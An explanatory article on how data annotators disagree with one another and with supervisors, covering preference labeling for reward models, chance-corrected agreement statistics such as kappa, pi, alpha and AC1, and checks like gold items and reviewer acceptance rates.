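# Disagreement among data annotators and between annotators and their supervisors: measurement, causes and effects on trained models

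## Annotators, supervisors and the labels they disagree about

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw data to train or test machine-learning models. A label may be the species of a plant in a photograph, a score for an essay, or a decision about which of two chatbot answers is better. The people who assign labels are called annotators, and some projects now use a language model as an annotator too. The supervisor is whoever sets the task, usually a researcher, reviewer or manager, and the labels should reflect that person's judgement. Supervisors convey most of that judgement to annotators through written guidelines.

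Annotators often give the same item different labels, which is easy to notice because many projects collect several labels per item. Disagreement between annotators and their supervisor is harder to notice because, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out, nobody would need annotators if the correct label were available for every item. A supervisor can compare labels with her own judgement only on a sample.

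### From guidelines to a trained model

In a preference comparison, a common task in chatbot training, an annotator judges which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. For example, a user might ask for a Python function that averages a list of numbers. Answer 1 is four lines long, has no comments and works on every input. Answer 2 is longer, tidy and well commented, but it crashes when the list is empty.

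Annotation starts with the supervisor's guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set written at NVIDIA for a public collection of more than 40,000 comparisons between two answers. Annotators first flag prompts that they should not rate, such as requests for medical advice. They then rate each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness before comparing the two. For code, the guidelines also tell them to consider whether the answer has enough comments and follows an established coding style.

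Three to five annotators then work on the item independently. Each picks a point on a scale from −3 (Answer 1 is much better) to 3 (Answer 2 is much better), with no zero, and writes a sentence or two of justification. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Two outside companies recruited and managed them, so supervision passed through a chain of people rather than a single supervisor.

Suppose four annotators like an answer's tidy code and rate it 2, 2, 2 and 1, while a fifth notices that the code crashes and rates it −3. Wang and colleagues average the three closest labels and round the result, discarding the item if those three lie more than two points apart. The faulty answer therefore gets a 2. The rule excludes an outlying label whether it comes from a careless annotator or, as here, from the only one who noticed the fault.

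Other projects put more weight on adjudication, which means settling conflicting labels by discussion or by a reviewer's decision. In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had two annotators independently label each prompt of a Chinese dataset. When the two disagreed, they discussed the case using the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Unresolved cases went to the data teams and finally to the algorithm's developers. One team then checked 30% of the labels and a second team made its own 30% check, before the researchers validated the result. The reviewers also encountered items with gold labels, which the teams had already agreed to treat as correct.

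The final label becomes one training example for a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual method, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two such scores into a probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scored option a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nobody has to supply an absolute score. The reward model only has to rank the two options in each pair correctly.

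The reward model then stands in for the annotators. In the method that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, have it write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. When Wang and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter model this way, its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model built from their English-language comparisons, but only to 69.8 with one built from their multilingual comparisons. No annotator judged the answers that the model wrote during this training, so any pattern in the original labels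 affects far more answers than the annotators saw.

This is one of several methods in use today. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes direct preference optimization, which updates the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer against a known solution instead of collecting preference labels for correctness. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. The model then acts as the annotator and, like a human annotator, may not apply the criteria as their author meant them.

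### Three comparisons

An annotator's label can differ from another annotator's, from the supervisor's, or from the same annotator's earlier label. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) reports the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's terms for three kinds of agreement: reproducibility is agreement among annotators, accuracy is agreement with a given standard, and stability is agreement with oneself. The usual way to measure stability is a test-retest check, in which annotators label some items again after a delay.

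Few projects check whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Yet inconsistency limits how accurate labels can be. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. When an annotator changes a label, at most one of the two versions can match a fixed gold label, so a 25% rate of change means that at least one in eight of all the labels given is wrong by that standard, however good the gold labels are.

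The three comparisons can give different results. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports all of them for one task, in which annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But when annotators saw a pair again, no rating changed by more than one point, though that is a lenient test on a five-point scale. The annotators also rated some pairs of identical responses, for which the right answer was known in advance. The low agreement and steady individual ratings together suggest that these annotators were applying different standards rather than guessing.

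*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which annotators scored how subjective texts were, reports the opposite pattern. After a second round of labeling on 250 texts, two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The fairly good agreement in the second round does not show how much both annotators' scores had changed.

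### Agreeing and being right

Suppose the averaging function comparison is one of ten similar comparisons. The longer answer is correct in six of them, and the shorter answer is correct in the other four. The supervisor prefers the correct answer, while three annotators always prefer the longer one. The annotators agree with one another on all ten comparisons, and will do so again if they repeat the job next month, but they agree with the supervisor on only six.

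These labels are perfectly reliable, meaning that repeating the labeling would give the same labels, but not very valid, meaning that they don't capture the supervisor's intended concept well. Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, because annotators can share a flawed assumption or misread an instruction in the same way.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles refined a scheme for classifying television programmes by violence until annotators agreed closely. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, though few viewers would have grouped them together.

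Validity also depends on whose purpose the labels serve. Annotators who followed the NVIDIA guidelines and rewarded well-commented code did what their supervisor asked, but a user who only wants code that runs might call the same labels invalid. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the coding comparisons alone picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time on one benchmark, where chance is 50%. They suspect that the instructions about comments and style caused the low score. The score itself is weak evidence for this, since a reward model trained on an earlier dataset with no coding prompts also scored 54.8%. Better evidence comes from a second benchmark, where the coding reward model chose correctly 94.0% of the time when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and 52.2% when the reverse was true. The accuracy of a reward model trained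 on general prompts fell much less, from 90.4% to 67.5%.

The three annotators who prefer long answers differ from the supervisor according to a rule, which is systematic divergence. Random errors, such as slips of the mouse, depart from the intended label without any pattern, and adding annotators helps correct them. If each annotator errs independently on 20% of items with two possible labels, the majority label of three annotators is wrong on about 10% of items, and that of five on about 6%. Adding annotators who share the same rule doesn't help, because they all mislabel the same items.

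Annotators can diverge systematically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used as an annotator, tended to favour whichever answer came later, which their human annotators did not do to any significant degree, but Wen and colleagues describe the annotators' biases overall as mild.

### Five sources of a divergent label

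Why does a label miss what the supervisor meant? From a review of 132 publications and ten interviews, Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources.

| Source | Definition | Applied to the averaging function |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator skips the code and looks only at the layout |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not contain enough information to fix the label | The guidelines ask for correct code and for good comments, and do not rank the two |
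| Impossibility | The data do not contain enough information to fix the label | The user wrote "average" and may have wanted the median |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Both answers work; one annotator likes brevity, another likes explanation |
| Identity | The annotator does not belong to the intended population | A language model gives the label in a project about what programmers prefer |

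Identity is the odd one out, since the label itself may look fine. The trouble is that the wrong kind of annotator produced it.

Separating the sources of disagreement matters because they need different fixes. Retraining or replacing annotators can reduce error, but it cannot supply information missing from a prompt. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts the sources more coarsely, into annotation design, ambiguous text and annotators' perspectives, and puts unclear guidelines and careless annotators in the same group. To tell the sources apart, Harvey and colleagues suggest test-retest checks and letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label.

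In practice, these causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Xu and Jurgens observe that the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another, so whether the data contain enough information partly depends on what the supervisor asked. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions among the remedies for subjectivity. A supervisor can, for example, tell annotators to favor brevity, but researchers disagree about whether she should.

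### Noise, information, or a badly specified task

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise to remove, assuming that each item has one correct label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. Paid annotators get tired, and a few cheat, so it makes sense to collect several labels for each item and combine them. Xu and Jurgens trace the statistical version of this approach to Dawid and Skene (1979), whose method estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, so that reliable annotators count for more. Other researchers drop the disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a collection of preference comparisons, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus.

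Others see disagreement as information worth keeping, about the items or about the people who label them. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, which they took as a sign that noise alone could not explain it. Researchers who call themselves perspectivists go further and want datasets and models to preserve divergent opinions. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that the noise view conflates two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose label is far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, and a majority vote would discard her label. But she may belong to the community that a post insults and understand the post better than the other annotators do, in which case the average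 may reflect prejudice.

A third group reads disagreement as a sign that the supervisor has specified the task badly. Fleisig and colleagues mention that image labelers disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", which one more sentence of instructions would probably settle. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates such gaps in the guidelines from ambiguity in the text, and treats the gaps as design flaws that clearer instructions can fix. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which presents a test for reward models that handle images, took this approach. It used several pilots, with the instructions rewritten between them, and credits much of the improvement to telling annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

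One project can act on more than one of these views. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, had low agreement at first, so its developers clarified the guidelines, for instance on whether a coherence rating should take account of earlier turns in the conversation. They also collected up to five labels per item and kept the three that agreed most. When they chose how much disagreement to tolerate in the finished data, they acknowledged that some of the remaining differences could reflect individual preference rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

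## Statistics of agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percent agreement, the share of items they label the same way. If they sort 100 chatbot answers into "safe" and "unsafe" and match on 80, their percent agreement is 80%. With more than two annotators, researchers usually calculate the share of pairs that match on each item, then average it over all items. If three annotators label an answer safe, safe and unsafe, one of the three pairs matches, so the answer scores one third.

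Percent agreement is hard to compare across tasks, because annotators would match some of the time even if they never read the items. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that this chance agreement depends on the number of labels and how evenly annotators use them. Two annotators who pick labels with equal probability match half the time if there are two labels, but only a third of the time if there are three. If each instead gives one label to 95% of items and another to 5%, entirely at random, they match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

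Most agreement coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts expected agreement from observed agreement, then divides the result by 1 minus expected agreement, which is the largest possible improvement over chance. The coefficient is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

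### What counts as chance

To calculate expected agreement, a researcher has to assume how annotators would label by chance. The best-known coefficients differ mainly in that assumption.

Scott's pi (1955) estimates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels. If 35% of all labels are "statement" and 65% are "request", two random labels match with probability 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Cohen's kappa (1960) uses each annotator's own label proportions. If one annotator used "statement" for 30% of items and the other for 40%, the probability is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Artstein and Poesio give an example with these proportions in which two annotators agree on 70 of 100 utterances, so pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348.

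Kappa equals pi when both annotators use the labels in the same proportions, and otherwise exceeds it. Suppose two annotators agree that 40 answers are unsafe and 40 are safe, and disagree about 20 more. If each annotator calls 10 of those 20 unsafe, both coefficients are 0.60. If one annotator is stricter and calls all 20 unsafe, pi is still 0.60 but kappa rises to about 0.62. It seems odd that a consistent difference between two annotators raises a measure of their agreement.

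Artstein and Poesio think the oddity is less serious than it looks, because the two coefficients suit different purposes. They compare kappa to consulting two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The two will often disagree, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Most annotation projects instead test a procedure on a small sample and then have single annotators label the rest. These projects need to know how well any two annotators would match, so Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or a close relative. In practice the difference between the two coefficients is usually small, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

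Fleiss' kappa (1971) extends the calculation to three or more annotators. Despite its name, it generalises pi, because it calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Haber and colleagues (2023), in which three annotators decided whether each of 15,000 online comments contained an attack. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, and two out of three agreed on the rest. The share of matching pairs is therefore 0.494 + 0.506/3, or about 0.66. Haber and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.314, which implies an expected agreement of about 0.51. The observed agreement was therefore roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

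The statistician Kilem Gwet starts from a different picture of chance in his coefficient AC1. He supposes that annotators know the right label for most items and guess only on the hard ones, with each of the k available labels equally likely. He estimates how often they guess from how evenly the labels are spread, since frequent guessing would spread them out. If p is the share of all labels that fall in a given category, his estimate of the guessing rate is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by 1 − 1/k. A guess matches another label with probability 1/k. Multiplying the two gives

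expected agreement for AC1 = sum of p(1 − p) / (k − 1)

With two labels, chance agreement for AC1 is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotations that use one of the labels. This is 1 minus the chance agreement for pi. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises for pi and falls for AC1.

### Disagreements of different sizes

All the coefficients so far count a disagreement as a disagreement, whether an annotator gave a 4 instead of a 5 or a 1 instead of a 5. Krippendorff's alpha allows for degrees:

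alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset. If labels of the same item are as far apart on average as labels drawn at random, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 1 and alpha is 0.

The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels are identical and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference, and for ranked labels, it depends on how many labels in the data lie between the two ranks.

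Suppose one annotator scores four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 5 and 5. They match on two answers and differ by one point on the other two. If the scores are treated as unordered categories, observed disagreement is 0.5, expected disagreement is 0.79 and alpha is 0.36. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between scores, observed disagreement is still 0.5, but expected disagreement rises to 5.57 because two scores drawn at random are often three or four points apart, and alpha is 0.91.

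Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, uses the same ratio but, like ordinary kappa, calculates expected disagreement from each annotator's own distribution of labels. The weights are usually proportional to the distance between two labels or to its square. With squared weights, weighted kappa for the four answers is 0.90.

Choosing a distance partly means judging which disagreements matter. The NVIDIA preference scale has no zero, so −1 and 1 are neighbouring options, but they indicate opposite preferences. Squared differences make a disagreement between −1 and 1 four times as large as one between 1 and 2, whereas counting steps along the scale makes the two equal. Artstein and Poesio warn that for some tasks several distances are defensible and give different alphas for the same labels.

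When all disagreements count equally, alpha differs from pi only by a small correction for sample size. The derivation in Artstein and Poesio shows that alpha pools the annotators' labels, as pi does. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing coefficients, instead equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels.

Alpha also works when some labels are missing, as in the NVIDIA project, where some items have three labels and others five. The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item, whereas alpha uses whatever pairs of labels each item has and drops items with only one label. This works well if labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the items, such as a shift ending. If annotators skip the items they find hard, alpha measures agreement only on the easier ones and will tend to be too high.

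### The same raw agreement, two different results

The choice of coefficient matters most when one label is rare. The table shows two imaginary sets of 100 answers. In both, two annotators agree on 80 answers.

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 2 |
| Both say safe | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
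| Expected agreement, kappa and pi | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa and pi | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Expected agreement, AC1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In Table A each annotator calls 50 answers unsafe, so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In Table B each calls 12 answers unsafe. Expected agreement is then 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.7888, just below the observed 0.80, and kappa is 0.0112/0.2112, or about 0.05. For AC1, expected agreement in Table B is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.2112, and the coefficient is 0.5888/0.7888, or about 0.75.

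When nearly all items fall under one label, kappa, pi and alpha can be close to zero even though the annotators agree most of the time. This is called the prevalence problem. Safety labeling is especially prone to it, since most answers from a well-behaved chatbot are safe.

### A fault or a fair warning?

Feinstein and Cicchetti, writing for medical researchers in 1990, called it a paradox that kappa can be low when agreement is high. They proposed reporting agreement separately for each category. In Table B, the two annotators gave the label "unsafe" 24 times, and the other annotator matched it 4 times, or 17%. They gave the label "safe" 176 times, and the other annotator matched it 156 times, or 89%. In Table A, agreement is 80% for both labels.

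Gwet attributes the low kappa to how the statistic defines chance agreement. Annotators may choose "safe" most of the time because most of the answers are safe, yet kappa counts much of that agreement as chance. In his view, the 78 shared "safe" labels are mostly real agreement, and 0.75 is a better summary than kappa's 0.05.

Krippendorff takes the opposite view, as do Artstein and Poesio, who call the low value justified. Reliable annotators can tell the categories apart, and 78 shared "safe" labels are poor evidence that they can, because two people who called nearly everything safe would produce them too. If each annotator marked 12 of the 100 answers unsafe at random, the number marked unsafe by both would average between one and two. In Table B the number is two. Artstein and Poesio also show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels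 that the other confirms. In Table B that share is 2 out of 12, or 0.17, and a correction of 0.11 brings it down to a kappa of 0.05.

I find the second view more convincing for most annotation work because AC1 can be high even when annotators label at random. Suppose two annotators each mark 12% of the answers unsafe at random, without reading them. They match on about 79% of the answers. Kappa is correctly 0, but AC1 is about 0.73, hardly lower than in Table B. AC1 also rises when a supervisor adds a label that nobody uses. Adding an unused "unclear" option to Table A raises AC1 from 0.60 to 0.73, while kappa stays at 0.60.

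Feinstein and Cicchetti still have a point, because a low kappa does not show that the annotators were careless. If two annotators each have about an 85% chance of labelling any given answer correctly, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.49 when half the answers are unsafe but 0.15 when only 5% are. The low value is a good reason to distrust the labels, since most of the answers flagged as unsafe will be false alarms, but it is a poor measure of how well the annotators work.

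Kunilovskaya and colleagues report a real case of this problem. Pairs of annotators read descriptions of 71 annotation tasks and recorded, among other things, whether each description gave the nationality of the task's annotators. The pairs agreed on 88.7% of the tasks, yet alpha was −0.052. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative value to instability caused by very few positive cases, and advise against reading it as substantive disagreement. However, the published figures are possible only if the two annotators both said no on 63 tasks, disagreed on eight, and never both said yes. Eight tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but they provide no evidence that the annotators could agree on a positive case.

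### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers most often use one of two sets of thresholds to judge whether a coefficient is high enough. Landis and Koch (1977) called kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no evidence for these boundaries. For content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in social science, Krippendorff (1980) suggested relying on data with an alpha above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Carletta (1996) introduced Krippendorff's thresholds to language processing, where many researchers have aimed for 0.80 since.

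The two sets conflict on a coefficient of 0.65, which is "substantial" to Landis and Koch but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Krippendorff offered the 0.667 boundary cautiously, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". The labels also change as papers repeat them. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) cites previous research for a scale on which anything above 0.6 is almost perfect, but describes its own kappa of 0.68 as substantial.

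No single threshold could suit every task, because a coefficient depends on the labels and the items as well as on the annotators. If all categories are equally common and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong labels, the two annotators who are right 85% of the time have a kappa of 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. To reach 0.80 with two labels, each of them would have to be right about 95% of the time if the labels were equally common, and about 99% of the time if only 5% of the items were unsafe.

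Sharp cut-offs also give small differences too much weight. Artstein and Poesio built a three-category example in which pi is 0.7995 and kappa is 0.8013, so the same labels fail a 0.80 cut-off under pi but pass it under kappa. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) considers the usual cut-offs arbitrary. It advises researchers to justify the cut-off they use and, where possible, to compare their result with earlier work on a similar task.

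### The sample behind the number

Agreement on a sample only estimates agreement on the whole dataset, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. For Table A, where kappa is 0.60, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.76. That interval covers most of two Landis and Koch bands and includes values above and below 0.667. For Table B, the interval is about −0.17 to 0.27. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many items.

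Researchers usually estimate the confidence interval for alpha by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, to make a new sample of the same size, then recalculate alpha. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A test of whether agreement exceeds chance is much less useful. Cohen considered such a result trivial, since anyone collecting labels expects agreement far above chance.

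Measuring agreement on rare labels requires larger samples. Krippendorff recommends including enough items for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. In Table B, annotators would agree by chance that an answer is unsafe on 1.44% of items, so his rule requires about 350 items rather than 100. If each annotator called only 5% of answers unsafe, it would require 2,000. A project can save effort by adding answers that are likely to be unsafe, provided it reports the resulting coefficient as describing the enriched sample.

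The labels must also be independent. Krippendorff asks for three or more annotators who work separately, following written instructions fixed in advance. Labels that annotators have discussed, like the settled labels in the Chinese dataset described earlier, can't be used to measure how well the instructions work by themselves. Artstein and Poesio add that close colleagues of the researcher may agree because they know what the project is for, rather than because the guidelines are clear.

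Discarding outlying labels before calculating agreement causes a more serious distortion. Suppose five annotators flip coins to label each answer safe or unsafe, and the project keeps the three labels that agree best. At least three of the five labels must match, so the remaining labels always agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on a scale with more points, but a coefficient calculated after discarding outliers still overstates how well the original annotators agreed.

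### Choosing a coefficient

The form of the labels narrows the choice. This table draws on the recommendations of James and of Artstein and Poesio.

| Labels | Usual choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, two annotators | Pi or alpha to test a procedure; kappa to describe these two annotators | Low values when one label is rare |
| Unordered categories, three or more annotators | Fleiss' kappa, or alpha if labels are missing | Same |
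| Ordered categories | Weighted kappa for two annotators, alpha for any number | The result depends on the chosen distance |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha with squared differences | Several versions exist, with different assumptions |
| Marked passages of text | F1, or a version of alpha designed for passages | The result depends on how partial overlaps count |

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between annotators or random error. Some versions measure the reliability of a single annotator's score and others that of the average of several annotators' scores, which is higher, so a report needs to specify the version. An ordinary correlation is a poor substitute because it can be perfect even when two annotators never agree, as when one always scores two points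 higher than the other.

For marked passages, F1 treats one annotator's passages as correct and combines the share of the second annotator's passages that match the first's with the share of the first's passages that the second found. The score depends heavily on how it is calculated. *CoAM* (2024), a collection of sentences in which annotators marked multiword expressions, reports an F1 of 37.3% across its annotators. The figure is 52.2% under the more lenient method of an earlier project, which reported only its best-matching pair. F1 also does not correct for chance agreement.

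### What papers report

Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotators, 52% reported some measure of agreement. About half of the papers that reported agreement did not interpret the number, and some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. Few compared their result with earlier studies. Several reported Cohen's kappa for items labeled by more than two annotators, though the coefficient is defined for two. Most of the values of Krippendorff's alpha were below 0.667, and few exceeded 0.80.

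These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because Klie and colleagues drew on popular datasets from leading conferences. One member of the team classified every paper alone, checking the labels over several rounds, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own.

In a newer and larger survey, Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. They found that the share of tasks with a named measure of agreement rose from about 34% in 2018–2021 to 42% in 2022–2025. The rest include tasks for which no measure would make sense, such as those with one annotator. Alpha went from the least common of the three main coefficients to the most common, narrowly ahead of Fleiss' and Cohen's kappas. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less about quality control than papers that built datasets, even though such evaluations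 often support a paper's main claim.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the information for this count. Its alpha against settled human labels averaged 0.61, and the human annotators' alpha with one another averaged 0.59, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues say is "commonly regarded as decent agreement". Both are below Krippendorff's lower boundary. The counts of coefficients are more reliable, because alpha on which measure a paper used was 0.74 for the model and 0.82 for the human annotators.

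### Agreement and usable training data

Even a well-chosen agreement coefficient with a narrow confidence interval does not show whether labels are fit to train a model. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) argue that no threshold for the coefficient can guarantee that they are, because the effect of disagreement depends on its pattern as well as its amount. A model can often learn well despite many random errors, but fewer systematic errors can do more damage because the model may learn the rule behind them. They support this argument with simulations, described in a later section.

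Artstein and Poesio accept the result but not the conclusion that agreement is unimportant. In their view, researchers measure reliability to find out whether the labels capture something real, and a model can learn a pattern that means nothing. They still want acceptable agreement as a minimum requirement.

The two positions are compatible if researchers investigate low agreement but don't treat high agreement as a guarantee of good labels. Publishing the full table of who chose which label also helps. Pi was 0.60 for both pairs of annotators who matched on 80 answers, although one pair disagreed evenly in both directions and the other included a stricter annotator. A model trained on the stricter annotator's labels could learn her strictness, which researchers could see in the table but not in pi.

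## Measuring how far annotators depart from their supervisors

A supervisor can calculate every coefficient in the previous section without labeling any items herself. But to find out whether annotators label items the way she meant, she has to label some herself or judge some of their labels. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people, of whom eight informally looked through some of the labels to see whether they seemed right, and four compared labels with a gold set. Nobody published the results of these informal checks.

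### Gold items

Before annotation starts, the supervisor or a team of experts assigns gold labels to a small set of items. The project mixes these items, unmarked, into the annotators' ordinary work and calculates how often each annotator gives the gold label. Klie and colleagues report that projects retrain or remove annotators with low scores, or return their batches for another attempt, and give annotators with high scores harder work such as adjudication.

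*Play Favorites* (2025) describes a project in which three annotators scored each chatbot answer on several dimensions. A separate, more experienced team labeled 210 of the answers, chosen at random. The annotators matched that team's labels 91% of the time on average, and more than 84% of the time on every dimension. The project also used attention checks and removed annotators who repeatedly failed them. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but a careful annotator who misunderstands the task will pass them.

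Gold sets are usually small, so the scores are imprecise. If an annotator labels 80 of 100 gold items correctly, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 72% to 88%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre annotator from a good one.

Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that a gold set can also misrepresent the task and so miss the same problems every time. If the longer of two answers is better in 60% of the real comparisons but in 18 of the 20 gold items, the three annotators who always prefer the longer answer score 90% on the gold set and 60% on the job. Teams can easily build such a set by accident, for instance by keeping only items on which their experts agree at once. Drawing the items at random, as the *Play Favorites* project did, avoids this.

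Some projects save the cost of gold labels by scoring each annotator against the majority of the others. An annotator who is the only one following the guidelines then gets a poor score.

### Re-labeling a sample

The supervisor can label a random sample of finished work herself, without seeing the annotators' labels, instead of preparing test items in advance. The sample is representative of the task, and annotators cannot take extra care with the sampled items because they do not know which ones will be chosen. However, this method takes up the supervisor's time, and she discovers a misunderstanding only after annotators have acted on it.

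For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers occasionally did the task themselves and calculated how often each annotator chose the same summary as they did. Annotators also recorded their confidence, so the researchers could find the level above which a given annotator's choices would match theirs about 80% of the time. They left out comparisons on which either side was indifferent, which probably raises the agreement rate, because people tend to be indifferent about the closest pairs.

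In a quicker version, the supervisor sees each label and marks it right or wrong. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of items inspected. Klie and colleagues recommend that every project report this rate, though they found that most samples were too small to support firm conclusions. Seeing the label, however, changes what the supervisor is likely to decide.

### Reviewer acceptance rates

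Many projects routinely have reviewers check labels, and the acceptance rate is the share of labels that reviewers leave unchanged. Collecting it requires no extra work. Its weakness is anchoring, which means that a reviewer's judgement tends to drift towards the label the reviewer has already seen.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring with five trained students at MIT, who analysed the grammar of 360 sentences word by word. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed that student's work. Two more students each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that does this analysis automatically. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, and they had to explicitly approve or correct every word.

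This produced three finished versions of each sentence, which Berzak and colleagues used to grade the two parsers. Both parsers attached and labeled about 82% of words correctly when graded against the version that started from a person's work. Each scored 88% or 89% against the version that started from its own output, but only 84% or 85% against the version that started from the other parser's. Reviewers had evidently approved many labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

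To test whether those labels were acceptable alternatives, the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing their sources. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser produced, and the human label differed, the fifth student preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time, so most of these approved labels were worse. When both parsers had produced the approved label, the student preferred the human label 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest having people review the labels on which several programs agree and label the rest from scratch.

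Anchoring also inflates agreement between annotators who start from the same suggestions. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output.

An acceptance rate would exceed independent agreement even if reviewers had no bias. Suppose two people each make a slip on 3% of items. If they label separately, they disagree on about 6%, because both people's slips count. If one reviews the other's work and catches every slip, she changes only 3%. Equally good work can produce an acceptance rate of 97% and an agreement rate of 94%, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

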